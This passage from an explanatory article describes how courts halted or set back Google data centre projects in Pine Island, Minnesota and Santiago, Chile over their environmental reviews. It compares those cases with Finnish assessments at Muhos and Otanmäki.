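Courts have also halted or set back Google data centres in Minnesota and Chile because of their environmental reviews. In both places the court acted before the data centre was built.

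In Pine Island, a small city in southeastern Minnesota, Ryan Companies planned a data centre campus of about 195 hectares with Google as its first tenant. The nonprofit Minnesota Center for Environmental Advocacy sued over the environmental review, arguing that the review was not thorough enough and did not disclose basic information such as the project's size and expected water and energy use.

District judge Patrick Biren issued a temporary restraining order on 22 May 2026, Construction Dive reported. Construction was due to start in July, according to ENR's *Judge's Order Halts Google Data Center Project in Minnesota*. The judge found that the organisation had shown it might succeed in its case, and that its challenge "would be moot if construction begins". He did not rule that the review was unlawful. Ryan estimated that delays could cost about 5 million dollars or more, roughly half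 a percent of the project's value, which ENR puts at 1 billion dollars.

The parties settled five months later. The city council unanimously approved the agreement on 28 October, according to MPR News' *Proposed Google data center in Pine Island to undergo new environmental review* (2026). The Minnesota Pollution Control Agency will supervise a new review of water, energy, noise and light. Ryan and Google must then prepare a plan to reduce the effects and present it for public comment. Construction cannot begin until both the city and the state agency approve it. The city's earlier approvals remain in place.

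This gives the late review in Pine Island more direct power than a Finnish assessment, which only informs the permit decisions. The Minnesota review also starts with the site largely unchanged, so the agencies can consider a smaller or different project without first reconstructing what the developer removed.

Google obtained permits in 2020 for a $200 million data centre in Santiago. In February 2024, during a severe drought, the city's environmental court partly reversed the authorisation over the project's water use. The court thought it highly possible that the cooling would draw on Chile's water resources, and asked Google to respond to concerns about the city's main aquifer. In September 2024, Google said it would change the cooling system and start a new approval process "from scratch" at the same location, but gave no new timetable, according to CBS News' *Google halts plan for $200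 million data center in Chile*.

The court in Santiago intervened four years after the permits, much later in the process than the judge in Pine Island, but Google could still change the cooling design that had caused the problem. Cooling is also undecided at Muhos and Otanmäki, so the Finnish assessments can still influence it. They can't protect forest that has already been felled, and felling at Muhos had been under way for months when a court refused to suspend the earthworks.
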